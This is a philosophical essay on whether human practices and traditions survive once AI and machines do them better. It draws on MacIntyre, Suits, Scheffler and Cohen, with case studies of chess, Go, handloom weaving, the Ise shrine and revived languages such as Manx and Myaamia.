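Asking whether a task has one right answer is a good way to decide what people can give up in essay writing, but it works less well for chess. Many chess positions have exactly one winning move, yet people play because they want to find it themselves. Mathematicians might say something similar about looking for a proof. Some routine tasks also teach judgment that people will need later. Chopping vegetables beside a better cook, for example, may help someone learn to cook. Whether a task has one right answer therefore matters less than whether people who give it up can still learn to do the rest of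 the practice well.

AI can also weaken a practice without doing any of its work. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* suggests that systems that filter what people see online may insulate them from other viewpoints, depriving them of other ideas about what is good and worth aiming at. Painters who never see the work of a rival school have less to argue about, and MacIntyre holds that such arguments are part of how a practice develops.

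### Who pays for a practice?

MacIntyre distinguishes practices from the institutions that support them. For example, chess clubs support chess, laboratories support physics, and hospitals support medicine. Institutions deal mainly in external goods: they raise money, arrange people in ranks, and hand out pay and status as rewards. MacIntyre thinks they have to, because no practice lasts long without an institution to support it.

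This dependence is also dangerous, because an institution's pursuit of money and status can corrupt the practice it supports. A laboratory, for example, might reward results that make headlines more than sound experiments. MacIntyre thinks the people in a practice can resist this corruption only if enough of them are just, brave and truthful.

AI could harm a practice without anyone behaving badly, whereas MacIntyre holds that vice always plays some part in the corruption of institutions. A magazine pays illustrators because pictures help sell magazines, and that pay also keeps the practice of illustration going. If an AI system supplies, for almost nothing, pictures that sell magazines just as well, an editor can keep her illustrators only by spending money that her competitors save. She could go bankrupt even if she has all of MacIntyre's virtues.

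This is a small case of what Kulveit and colleagues fear for whole economies. On MacIntyre's account, it matters for practices in particular because institutions mostly paid for the products, and the internal goods came with the work at no extra cost.

Practices that need little money are in less danger. Choirs and chess clubs can survive on small subscriptions, but an orchestra of full-time players can't, and neither can a laboratory with a particle accelerator. A society made rich by AI could choose to pay for these, as governments already subsidize opera. But MacIntyre (2008) argues in *What More Needs to Be Said?* that the inequalities produced by advanced capitalist economies prevent people from achieving common goods, which is some reason to doubt that it would. A richer society would not help the illustrators if the new wealth went to people who didn't care about illustration.

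Giarmoleo, García Ruiz and colleagues are more hopeful about firms. In *Virtuous Organizations in the Age of AI* (2026), they use MacIntyre's ethics to propose how an organization that adopts AI could arrange its structures and practices to support good character. Their proposal is about what firms should do, so it doesn't settle whether a firm that followed it could keep up with cheaper rivals.

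### Are internal goods only enjoyment?

A skeptic might accept all of this and still say that "internal goods" just means fun. Even sympathetic writers can give this impression, as when the Effective Altruism Forum post defines internal goods as "intrinsic psychological rewards". If that were all they were, a well-designed game might replace fishing, provided it left people equally satisfied.

MacIntyre replies, following Aristotle, that enjoyment accompanies doing something well and that each activity has its own kind of enjoyment, so the prospect of enjoyment gives no good reason to choose one activity over another. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a person deciding between the cello and chess can sensibly ask which she would enjoy more. But it does show that the enjoyment depends on caring about doing the activity well. A cellist could not enjoy having played a passage well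 if she didn't care how she played.

MacIntyre's example of the child learning chess provides a better reply. MacIntyre has promised to keep the games winnable, which presumably means holding back. Suppose the child forgets this, wins a thrilling game at nine, and then learns that his teacher let him win. His enjoyment was real, but he didn't achieve what he thought he had, and he would be right to be disappointed. A chess program that adjusts its strength so that its owner wins half the time could provide years of such enjoyment.

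Excellence in a portrait is not a feeling that anyone has. Practices may also change people in ways that outlast any pleasure. *Practices, governance, and politics* describes them as "perfective of those who engage in them", meaning that they help people become better.

Another version of the objection concerns policy. People want very different things from work, so why should anyone be entitled to work that is a practice? In *Practice Reason and the Good*, Bernacchio and Sinnicks (2025) use MacIntyre's later account of human development to argue that there is a moral basis for demanding that work be organized as a practice, because practices help people learn to reason well about what to do. If they are right, a society in which AI systems did all the work would need to find this training elsewhere. It might find it in choirs, sports and family life, which MacIntyre also counts as practices.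 The argument therefore supports having *some* practices, but it gives the second fishing crew no special claim to survive.

### Practices that people should give up

Some practices may deserve to end. Whalers in open boats needed as much skill, courage and loyalty as any fishing crew, and were proud of their tradition. Few people now think these were good enough reasons to keep killing whales.

MacIntyre allows that some practices may be evil, though he is far from convinced that any are. He also denies that the virtues are a complete guide to conduct. He argues that a community with a common project needs both to praise the qualities that help it succeed and to prohibit acts that would destroy it, such as murder, theft and betrayal. A brave and modest man, he remarks, may still commit murder. A practice can therefore offer many internal goods and still be wrong by a standard from outside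 it.

This answers the objection, but if outside standards can condemn a practice, its internal goods are only one consideration in deciding whether to keep it, and they have to be weighed against safety, cost and the interests of everyone affected. Some harmless practices may also have little left to offer. MacIntyre himself says that traditions can stop progressing or degenerate.

Automating a bad practice doesn't always help. Machines can prevent harm to the people doing the work, such as fishermen drowning, but they may make things worse if the harm is in the result. A fleet of automated whaling ships would go on killing whales without the courage and fellowship of whaling crews.

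## Do people keep a practice going once machines do it better?

Chess players have faced this question the longest. In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. By the early 2000s leading players admitted they could not beat the best programs on an ordinary PC. Since then, anyone who only wanted to see the strongest chess has not needed human players.

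### Chess after Deep Blue

People kept playing chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Far fewer are active, since many people sign up and then stop playing, but nothing on that scale existed in 1997. Professional chess survived too. In 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju, aged 18, won the world title from Ding Liren in a match with a prize fund of $2.5 million. Programs could not enter, and consulting one during a game is cheating.

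Serious chess players all use chess programs, called engines, away from the board. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) used engines to judge more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that play had improved fairly steadily over four decades. The youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when strong engines and the internet arrived together, but the neural-network engines of the late 2010s had not yet made much difference to the very best players.

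Children also kept training for years. In 1958 Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, at 15 years and 6 months, an age record that stood until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months, and it has since fallen to 12 years and 4 months. Bilalić and colleagues credit engines, home computers and the internet, which gave talented children in countries with little chess tradition the kind of help that once required a strong club or a coach.

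Chess was well placed to survive machines that played it better, because nobody needed the moves for anything outside the game. A magazine that wants pictures can replace its illustrators with an AI system, but chess fans who want to see two people compete can't get that from an engine. The rule against engine help keeps the contest between the two players.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Computers were slow to master it, but they did so much sooner than many people expected. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and some observers predicted that human Go would disappear.

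*Ten Years After the AlphaGo Shock* (*Dong-A Ilbo*, 2026) reports an estimate that about 9.2 million South Koreans knew how to play Go in 2015 and 8.83 million in 2023, a drop of about 4 percent. This small drop is weaker evidence that people are keeping the game going than it seems, because someone who learned Go in 1985 still knows how to play. The total would fall slowly even if children had stopped learning altogether.

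Professional Go is better documented. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) uses 30,995 official matches among 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) uses a historical database with 31,559 games by 1,852 human players from 2016 to 2024. The database has more games per year for this period than for 1992 to 2015, although better record-keeping may explain some of the increase. Beheim describes today's international Go community as the largest ever.

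The players also got better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the researchers had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, simulate 10,000 game patterns, then compared the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the program's preferred one. The quality of human moves stayed nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

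Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in their data. After AlphaGo, this move came earlier in the game. Their regression also implies that these new moves were noticeably worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo and that most of the gap closed afterward, so professionals had apparently become better at choosing new moves.

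Memorizing the program's answers may explain part of the improvement in human Go play, but it can't easily explain all of it. Shin and colleagues found that players also improved on the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which were about 60 percent of the total. Moves after move 20 improved too, and by that point 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also got better at replying to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line.

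A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the improvement, but Bilalić and colleagues describe a further check. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

### Did the players all start to play alike?

The novelty did not last, at least in the openings. Beheim examined 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had only a modest, brief effect on the first few moves. The rate of change spiked in 2018 and then returned to earlier levels. Variety in the first two moves had peaked in the early 1980s and reached its lowest point in 2012, before AlphaGo existed. Beheim connects the decline to players' shift from many small groups to a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes from this that anyone who blames AI for conformity has to separate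 the program's effect from that of the networks that spread its moves.

This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding, because a game can open with two ordinary moves and become unprecedented at the ninth. But a novelty index developed by Hong Soon-man of Yonsei University shows a similar rise and fall. According to *Dong-A Ilbo*, the index was a little above 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 in 2015, rose to nearly 0.6 after AlphaGo, and fell again once professionals began to study seriously with KataGo around 2019. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* also describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo's successor.

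Some professionals, such as Kim Ji-seok, are unworried. He told *Dong-A Ilbo* that players always copied the openings of the leading masters and now copy AI, which offers them more variety. Play after the opening gives his view some support. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above the level of earlier decades. Modern professionals leave more fights unresolved at once, as strong engines do, but they make more errors as those fights accumulate. They seem to have taken on a harder kind of game, which is hard to dismiss as mere copying.

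### What did Lee Sedol lose?

The Go player Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, after 25 years as a professional. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one player, he would not be at the top, because AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He also had other reasons. Futurism reports that he had left the Korean professional league over its handling of money, and that he told Yonhap his nationality kept him out of the leagues in China and Japan. His retirement is therefore poor evidence that AI alone makes champions quit.

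In 2024, Lee Sedol said that people used to be in awe of creativity, originality and innovation, but that much of this had vanished since AI appeared, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. According to The Decoder, he saw Go as an art form tied to his own character. Yeon (2026), in *A Life in Go Shaken by AlphaGo*, writes that AI had changed what it meant to be a professional, and that this was a major factor in Lee's decision to retire.

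The substitution test helps explain why the title of best human player, still open to Lee, was not enough for him. A player who wants to beat other people can still do so, but Lee seems also to have wanted to be at the frontier of knowledge about Go, and after 2016 no human was. Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. Ke kept competing and won more international titles, so the same discovery can end some players' reasons to train but not others'.

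Korean Go professionals used to meet to analyze games together, but now they review their games with the Go program KataGo instead. *Professionals' Study Groups Wither* (*Segye Ilbo*, 2026) quotes an official of the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is the Korean name for Go) as saying that this culture had gradually disappeared and that Sosohoe, a long-established study group, had lost its basis.

Young people still train to become Go professionals, at least in some places. *Ryu Dong-wan on the Future of Korean Go in the AI Era* (*Kyunghyang Shinmun*, 2026) describes an academy in Seoul where about 30 trainees aged 11 to 19 hope to turn professional, though one academy can't show whether the national total is rising or falling. Ryu, who runs the academy, worries that pupils who get answers immediately from AI may lose the ability to think for themselves. Some pupils used to live with a master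 and learn manners and bearing from him as well as technique, but a teenager can now become very strong by training alone with a computer.

If every Go player consulted the same program, tournaments could continue, but players could lose much of the argument through which they develop their standards. On MacIntyre's account, that would be a loss even if the games were better than ever. Players would also depend on the program. Hong Min-pyo, who coaches the Korean national team, told *Dong-A Ilbo* that training new professionals could become difficult if KataGo stopped receiving updates.

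Spectators lost less, and Kim thinks Go has kept its following because fans care more about watching two people do their utmost than about seeing the right answer. If he is right, prizes and sponsorship can continue for the players fans want to watch, but they do less for the players below them. Lee argues in *Seoul Shinmun*'s *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match* (2026) that AI has widened the gap in strength because the top players make better use of it.

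### When people needed the product

Handloom weavers had no rule to keep machines out, and most people who bought cloth didn't care who made it. George Henry Wood, a statistician who studied the British cotton trade, estimated that it had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and about 43,000 in 1850, after power looms had spread. Within another generation the occupation had almost disappeared. Wages collapsed long before the last weavers stopped, so many families spent years working harder for less pay.

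Handweaving has survived on a large scale in India, where the handloom census of 2019–20 counted about 3.5 million workers, down from about 4.3 million ten years earlier. Indian law reserves certain kinds of cloth for handlooms, but even with this protection, most weaver households in the census earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, roughly $70 at the time. Some weavers love the work, but others may stay because they have no better option, so a large number of practitioners does not by itself show that a practice is healthy.

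Apprentices would be a better sign, but they are hard to count because many weavers learn at home from relatives. Smaller crafts have the same problem. *Artisan behind Korea's legendary baduk boards* (Park, 2026) profiles Shin Wan-sik, 75, who has made Go boards for 60 years. His company holds 70 percent of the Korean market and sells everything from $3 folding boards to museum pieces. His sons are helping it expand exports, but that does not necessarily make them successors to the craft, because selling boards abroad takes different skills from making them.

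Weaving survived in places as a skill, but mostly not as an ordinary livelihood. Chess and Go kept their professionals because the public would pay to see people play, but few people will pay to watch someone weave.

### The practices that nobody studies

A list of well-documented cases like these will make survival look more common than it is. Researchers can study Go because thousands of people still play it and enthusiasts have preserved four centuries of games, but a practice that died in 1900 has no practitioners to interview and often no records. Historians of literature have the same problem with lost books, and Beheim cites work that studies how much medieval writing survived by using ecologists' methods for estimating unseen species. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for practices.

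People have abandoned some practices once machines did them better. Until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories and armies employed people called computers to do long calculations by hand. They had methods for dividing the work and catching errors, and surely some of them took pride in it. A few people still compete at mental arithmetic, but nobody gets a team together to calculate artillery tables by hand for pleasure.

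Even when a practice survives, studies of it can also be biased by who is missing from the data. Shin and colleagues compared each professional Go player with himself over time, so the departure of weaker players can't explain the improvement they found. But their data include only people who played, which leaves out any gifted child who heard about AlphaGo and took up something else.

The evidence therefore shows that people can keep a practice going after machines surpass them, but it can't show that they usually will. It also comes mostly from activities that were games to begin with, and the harder cases are those in which people needed the result.

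### Does a practice without a need become a game?

If machines supplied all the cloth anyone wanted, and a woman went on weaving by hand because she enjoyed it, it would be natural to say that weaving had become a kind of game for her. Whether that is true depends on what a game is. The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known definition in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts:

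1. The player aims at a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
2. The player may use only certain means to reach it.
3. The rules forbid more efficient means in favor of less efficient ones. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
4. The player accepts these rules just because they make the activity possible.

The contented weaver fits because she wants cloth but rules out the power loom so that she can weave. An Indian weaver who can't afford a power loom does not fit, because she hasn't chosen the obstacle.

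A village choir is not a game on Suits's definition, because its members want to sing together and are not avoiding a more efficient way to do it. So an activity that nobody needs is not automatically a game. It becomes one when people could reach its goal more easily but give up the easier way for the sake of the activity. AI could give people this choice in many more activities by supplying easier ways to reach their goals.

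Suits imagined a utopia in which machines provide all the goods anyone could want, people have no psychological troubles, and nothing is left to discover. One inhabitant, John Striver, builds houses because he wants to work, although anyone can have a house by asking. Another, William Seeker, investigates scientific questions whose answers he could look up. Suits argues that both men are playing games, and that an ideal life would therefore consist of playing games. AI in mathematics already makes Seeker's situation a little more realistic.

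But the book's main character, the Grasshopper, has a vision in which people like Striver and Seeker decide that if their lives are only games, those lives are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that people build better houses than machines do, and that long-solved problems need solving again. Suits gives no simple reply, and he may not have trusted his own utopia.

### Is it enough to play?

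C. Thi Nguyen offers a more encouraging account in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He distinguishes *achievement play*, in which people play because they value winning, from *striving play*, in which they adopt the goal of winning temporarily because they want the struggle. A striving player has to try hard, since otherwise there is no struggle, but she can lose and still have had the struggle she wanted. She may refuse to read a strategy guide if it would spoil close games with her husband.

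Most amateurs barely noticed Deep Blue because they play for the sake of the struggle, which is called striving play. A stronger machine doesn't change their struggle at the board, just as a car doesn't change a runner's race. Players who want an achievement beyond the struggle are more exposed. In 2019, Lee could still find as hard a struggle as ever, but it could no longer bring him the achievement he wanted.

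Scheffler is less sure that games can stand alone. He calls games such as Monopoly "self-contained bubbles of significance" and suggests that they appeal partly because they offer relief from the burden of pursuing things that really matter. If so, games depend on people having other things in their lives that do matter, and they might lose their appeal in an infertile world where people had lost those things. Scheffler also considers the opposite possibility, that people would cling to games as a tolerable imitation of significance, as the characters in *The Children of Men* lavish attention on dolls and pets.

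He has in mind recreational games that take little skill, so his account applies better to Monopoly than to a life in professional Go. For someone who has trained since she was six, the game is part of what matters to her, not a break from it. And in a succession with people, children, friends, the relief of pain and much else would still matter outside the bubble. People would lose the part of ordinary seriousness that comes from others depending on their work.

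The case for contentment is that people already spend much of their time on activities nobody needs, such as amateur football and choirs, and don't feel cheated. The skill and friendships involved are real. MacIntyre's internal goods, which people gain only by taking part in a practice such as chess, don't depend on anyone needing the practice. Need can also make a practice worse for the people in it. The handloom weavers of the 1830s would have been better off weaving for fun on a secure income than weaving to make a living.

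But some people want to be useful, and no game can give them that. Suppose a weaver's neighbors could have machine-made cloth for free but buy hers so that she will feel needed. She is then like a child whose chess teacher lets him win. If they buy it because they prefer cloth made by a person, she really is supplying something they want, but a society can't count on enough people preferring it to keep every weaver busy.

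Recruits may also be hard to find, as with the fishing crew. A child can still fall in love with Go, but it's harder to see who would spend seven years learning to make Go boards if a machine made better ones for free.

It is reasonable, then, for people who wanted the activity itself to be content, provided that enough newcomers join to keep it going. It is much less reasonable to expect contentment from people who wanted others to depend on their work. Telling them they are free to carry on as before doesn't address their complaint, which is that others no longer depend on them.

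## Why might a tradition need successors and not just a record?

Shin Wan-sik, the Korean maker of Go boards, may never train a successor, but somebody could film him at work from every angle before he retires. The village choir could record all its carols and store them with the scores and long interviews with the old tenor. Even when everything that anyone can write down or film is safe, the members of a tradition might still want people to receive what they hand on, and they might also know more than an archive can hold.

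### Custodians of a tradition

Scheffler defines traditions as existing to preserve what people value beyond a single lifetime. He sees them as a response to a problem: people nearly always want what they value to last, but they can't help it last after they die. Leaving instructions and money in a will helps a little. A tradition can do much more, because it has more resources than any one person, and of different kinds. Someone who loves the carols can teach a few children, but a choir with a repertory and a habit of recruiting may keep going for centuries.

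Members of a tradition can therefore think of themselves as custodians of values that will one day belong to other people. A value passes to someone only when that person comes to hold it, so they can't pass it on just by storing it safely, as they could with goods in a warehouse. The tenor would fail as a custodian if he stored every carol but nobody ever cared about them again.

A tradition also gives people what Scheffler calls a *personalized* relation to the future. He notes that few people hope to outlive all their friends, partly because they would rather be spared the grief, but he thinks there is another reason. If you die while people you love are still alive, your death pulls you out of relationships that you can imagine resuming. The future then seems less like a gathering of strangers and more like "a party one had to leave early". Scheffler insists that this comfort involves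 no false belief that you will survive, so he sees no basis for calling it irrational.

Friends die too, so this solution doesn't last long. A recording might help people remember the tenor, but it can't give him company. A tradition or community can provide something like the company of friends, with people he will never meet. He can't know who will be singing in a hundred years, but if they sing his carols and argue about the same awkward harmony in the third verse, he can picture himself at home among them.

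It matters what our successors are like. *Death and the Afterlife* (Lerner, 2015), a review of the book that grew out of Scheffler's lectures, notes that Scheffler conceded to his critics that matters might be different if we thought our successors would be "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved". Lerner takes this to mean that humanity's survival matters to us partly because we expect some cultural similarity with our successors. Traditions are one way people try to bring that similarity about.

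Some projects depend on a tradition without aiming to prolong it. A composer who writes a carol in the village style for this Christmas needs the earlier carols and a choir to sing hers, but she may not mind much whether anyone sings it in fifty years. The tenor's project aims at the tradition's survival, so a lack of successors threatens it more.

### An archive that nobody opens

Suppose the carol archive is complete, secure and easy to use, but nobody ever opens it. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what we wanted to preserve. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin raises this question in her comment on Scheffler, "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?" According to a reader's notes on it, *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she thinks doomsday dismays us less because it would destroy particular valued things than because it would mean the end of "acting on reasons and of valuing".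 She says that some valuable things ought to end, and that people's values change over time, which can be hard to accept without being a catastrophe. In her view, doomsday would be so dispiriting because valuable things would disappear for no reason, or for bad ones.

On this view, the unopened archive is a poor substitute for a choir because it preserves the songs without anyone continuing to value them. But Shiffrin's view doesn't require successors to *this* tradition. If the village's teenagers learned the carols, thought about it, and formed a gospel choir instead, valuing would continue as vigorously as before. She is also less troubled by human extinction if another rational species follows us and appreciates what we valued and why. That is one reason to ask whether AI systems could be successors.

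The tenor would not be satisfied with gospel, and G. A. Cohen explains why better than Shiffrin does. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, defended a kind of conservatism late in life. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) argues for a bias toward keeping existing valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and also for its special relation to them. He adds briefly that people should accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything to their own purposes.

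Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of a person who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person has treated the first statue as a mere container for beauty. By the same reasoning, even a magnificent archive would not make up for the end of an ordinary choir, because the choir was valuable in its own right. If the archive also has value apart from its usefulness, Cohen's bias toward keeping existing valuable things gives people a reason to keep it too, even when nobody opens it.

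Matthes (2013), in *Engaging with the Past*, argues that we have reason to preserve something only if, and because, somebody can engage with it. He imagines the *Mona Lisa* in a lightless vault three miles underground, where robots maintain it but nobody will ever see it again. The painting is still worth valuing, he says, but this isn't a way of respecting it. The point is even stronger for activities, because Matthes concludes that a practice can't be preserved at all unless someone engages in it. Unlike a book, which can sit unread on a shelf, the tango exists as an activity only while people dance it, however many films of it they keep.

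That seems right about the tango and the carols. But his principle is about whether people *can* engage with a thing, and someone may still read an archive that nobody has opened. The case for keeping the archive depends on that chance.

Cohen's view has its own problem, because a replacement also becomes an existing valuable thing once it is there, as Bader (2013) points out in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays. A follower of Cohen should dread the gospel choir in advance, but once it has been singing for a while she should be glad of it, or at least stop regretting it. Bader takes this as a reason to drop the idea that existing things have extra value, and to say instead that they have a status people should respect. But the shift in attitude isn't so strange as a description of real traditions, since the carols probably replaced something older and the tenor isn't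 troubled by that.

Attachment may be a simpler explanation than either value or status. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, observes that people become attached to things that are part of their lives, and that breaking these attachments hurts. This is a reason to favor the choir, whose twenty singers are attached to it, over the unopened archive, which nobody is attached to. But the reason weakens as the singers die, so it may be weakest when the choir is closest to ending.

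### What a record leaves out

So far we have assumed a perfect archive. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave an argument for doubting that a written archive could be perfect. In a 1945 lecture and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. Imagine a good chess player who tells a bad one every rule and piece of advice he can think of. The bad player may memorize all of it and still play stupidly, because he also has to see when each piece of advice applies. The good player could add advice about applying the advice, but the bad player would need to apply that sensibly too, and so on without end, so at some point he has to be able to apply advice without being told how.

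Some philosophers reply that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. They generally add that a person has to grasp the relevant fact in a practical way, and nobody gets that grasp just from reading.

Ryle's argument works best against manuals. A film of Shin's hands shows things that he could never put into words, and apprentices have always learned partly by watching. What the film can't do is watch them back. A master notices that the apprentice is pressing too hard and tells him so, or takes the tool away and shows him again. (An AI tutor trained on the films might do some of this.)

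People may also not know what they need to record. The United States made Fogbank, a classified material, for nuclear warheads in the 1980s and needed it again two decades later. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process remained and that nearly all the experts had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process as well as they could, but the product came out wrong. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, and that modern cleaning removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a careful record might have left it out.

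Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that an art unused for a generation "is altogether lost". His example was the violins of Antonio Stradivari, which scientists with microscopes had failed to reproduce.

Old Italian violins are a weak example of a lost craft. In blind tests published in 2014, ten distinguished soloists tended to prefer new violins to old Italian ones, including several by Stradivari, and could not reliably tell which were which. This doesn't show that a lost craft can be recovered, because people never stopped making violins. But archaeologists have taught themselves to make Stone Age tools thousands of years after their ancestors gave them up, guided only by the old tools and the stone chips found around them. It took them years of trial and error. "Altogether lost" is therefore too strong, but anyone with a craft to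 hand on would still worry if recovering it could take someone a decade.

### Rebuilding the shrine at Ise

The Ise shrine in central Japan is one of the most important in Shinto, and its keepers preserve it by rebuilding it every twenty years. Carpenters build new copies of the main buildings on empty plots beside the old ones, priests move the sacred objects across at night, and workers take the old buildings down. Artisans also remake more than 1,500 treasures and garments, from swords to silk robes. The first rebuilding of the Inner Shrine took place in 690 and the sixty-second in 2013. Preparations for the next, due in 2033, began in 2025.

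Rebuilding every twenty years suits a carpenter's career. He can help as a beginner in his twenties, do the skilled work in his forties and supervise in his sixties, so each rebuilding includes people who remember the last one. Nobody knows whether the interval was originally chosen for this reason. It may have been chosen for ritual purity, or because of how quickly thatch decays and bare wooden posts rot in the ground, in which case the training was a lucky by-product.

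Ise is a difficult case for Cohen because its keepers regularly dismantle a fine building to put up another that is no better, which looks like the exchange he objected to. They treat the old timber with care and reuse much of it in other shrines, but they don't keep the building. One possible answer is that worshippers value the shrine as something that continues through its rebuildings. Nebel similarly suggests that, with pleasures, people may be attached to a kind of experience and not to any one instance of it.

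If robots rebuilt the shrine at Ise from a perfect scan, the worshippers would still have an identical shrine, but the line of carpenters would end. As with the cathedral, how much that matters to someone depends on whether she sees building the shrine as part of the devotion.

Civil wars interrupted the shrine's rebuildings once, for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, several times longer than Polanyi's single generation. When work resumed, the builders had old documents to go by, and carpenters elsewhere in Japan had never stopped working in timber. Historians think some details changed all the same. Records helped revive the rebuilding, but the people who read them already knew how to build.

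### Languages that came back

Manx is the Celtic language of the Isle of Man. Ned Maddrell, usually counted as its last native speaker, died in 1974. The Irish Folklore Commission had recorded him and other old speakers in 1948. A primary school that teaches in Manx opened in 2001, and some children have since grown up speaking it at home. When UNESCO listed the language as extinct in 2009, pupils at the school wrote to ask what language they were writing in, and UNESCO changed the entry.

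The recordings helped Manx survive, but so did people who learned to speak it. In the 1940s and 1950s, enthusiasts visited the last native speakers at home and learned from them, then taught others. Manx came very close to having no speakers, but it always had some.

The last fluent speakers of Myaamia, the language of the Miami people of the American Midwest, had died by the 1960s. Starting in the late 1980s, the linguist David Costa worked out its grammar from written documents, some of which French missionaries had compiled around 1700. Daryl Baldwin, a member of the tribe, learned the language from such sources and raised his children with it. Related languages that still had speakers helped fill gaps. For about thirty years, Myaamia had existed mostly in papers that almost no one used, but keeping them was worthwhile because somebody eventually wanted them.

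A revived language differs somewhat from the original. Missionaries wrote down prayers and the names of plants but were less interested in jokes or in how parents talk to babies, so modern families have to supply much of that themselves. An eighteenth-century speaker who heard them would probably notice an accent and some odd expressions. But he would also hear Miami children speaking Myaamia, which is roughly what he would hope for if he had a personalized relation to the future.

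Nebel points out that Cohen's bias gives us no reason to bring back something that no longer exists, since it favors only existing things. Yet, to use Nebel's example, we would surely have reason to recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. Scheffler ties our reasons to what we value, but he also holds that we can value only what we are acquainted with, and Baldwin had never met a fluent speaker of Myaamia. Nebel's solution is that some things are worth caring about for their own sakes and have a good of their own, so coming back could be good for them, but it is odd to think of a language as better off. Scheffler also mentions a plainer reason, that taking part in a tradition connects people to those who came before them. The learners of Myaamia wanted that connection, and reading about their ancestors' language would not have given them as much of it.

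Under the definition in Article 2 of UNESCO's 2003 convention, intangible cultural heritage is "transmitted from generation to generation" and "constantly recreated by communities and groups". The convention lists documentation, teaching and revitalization among the ways to safeguard a practice, with the aim of keeping it viable. By this standard, films of a dance that nobody dances are not living heritage. A treaty can't settle what is valuable, but this one clearly allows successors to alter what they receive.

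### Traditions that members choose to end

The convention protects only heritage compatible with human rights, and some traditions plainly fail that condition. In late nineteenth-century China, parents joined societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Within a few decades, a custom that had lasted for centuries was disappearing. Foot-binding needed successors to continue, but it shouldn't have had any. We should want only a record of it, such as the tiny shoes that museums still keep.

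The Shakers are a harder case because they harmed nobody. They are a Christian sect in the United States, known for plain furniture and ecstatic worship, and because they are celibate they have always depended on converts. In 1957 their leaders at Canterbury, New Hampshire, closed the covenant that new members had to sign, by some accounts because they feared newcomers would be after the society's money. The last Shaker at Canterbury died in 1992, and the village is now a museum with its buildings and furniture preserved. The community at Sabbathday Lake, Maine, rejected the decision and kept admitting people, and it still had a few members in the 2020s.

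Shiffrin would distinguish the end of Canterbury from an asteroid strike, because Canterbury's leaders closed membership for considered reasons. Good custodians may even have to do this if the only people who want to join don't share the values they would inherit. Nebel cites her related suggestion that a conversation or a concert can be spoiled by going on too long. But a religion has no obvious natural end point, and the believers in Maine did not think theirs was over. Members who want to stop can leave, but if others want to continue, it is hard to see what entitles those who want to stop to close the tradition to everyone else.

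### Do successors owe the dead anything?

A fourteen-year-old girl in the tenor's village might rather play football on Thursdays than join the choir. She never agreed to be anybody's successor. It would be unfair to tell her she must join because people who died before she was born were counting on it, and more unfair still if every earlier generation could make the same demand.

A tradition can need successors without anyone having a duty to become one, just as a play needs an audience although nobody is obliged to attend. On Nebel's reading of Scheffler's account, the girl's reasons to sustain something depend on her valuing it, and she has no general obligation to value everything that is valuable. She is therefore free to decline, and she doesn't wrong the tenor by doing so, even if he dies disappointed. Whether past sacrifices for a project create a debt is a separate question.

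Nebel thinks people have more responsibility than this implies. He doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but he thinks it would be wrong to let them be destroyed if he could easily prevent it. Much depends on how easy that is. The village can keep the scores dry with almost no effort, but singing the carols properly means giving up Thursdays for years. People outside a tradition may therefore have a duty to preserve a record of it, even if they have no duty to spend their time practicing it. The record lets someone not yet born choose whether to take up the tradition, as the missionaries' papers did for the Miami.

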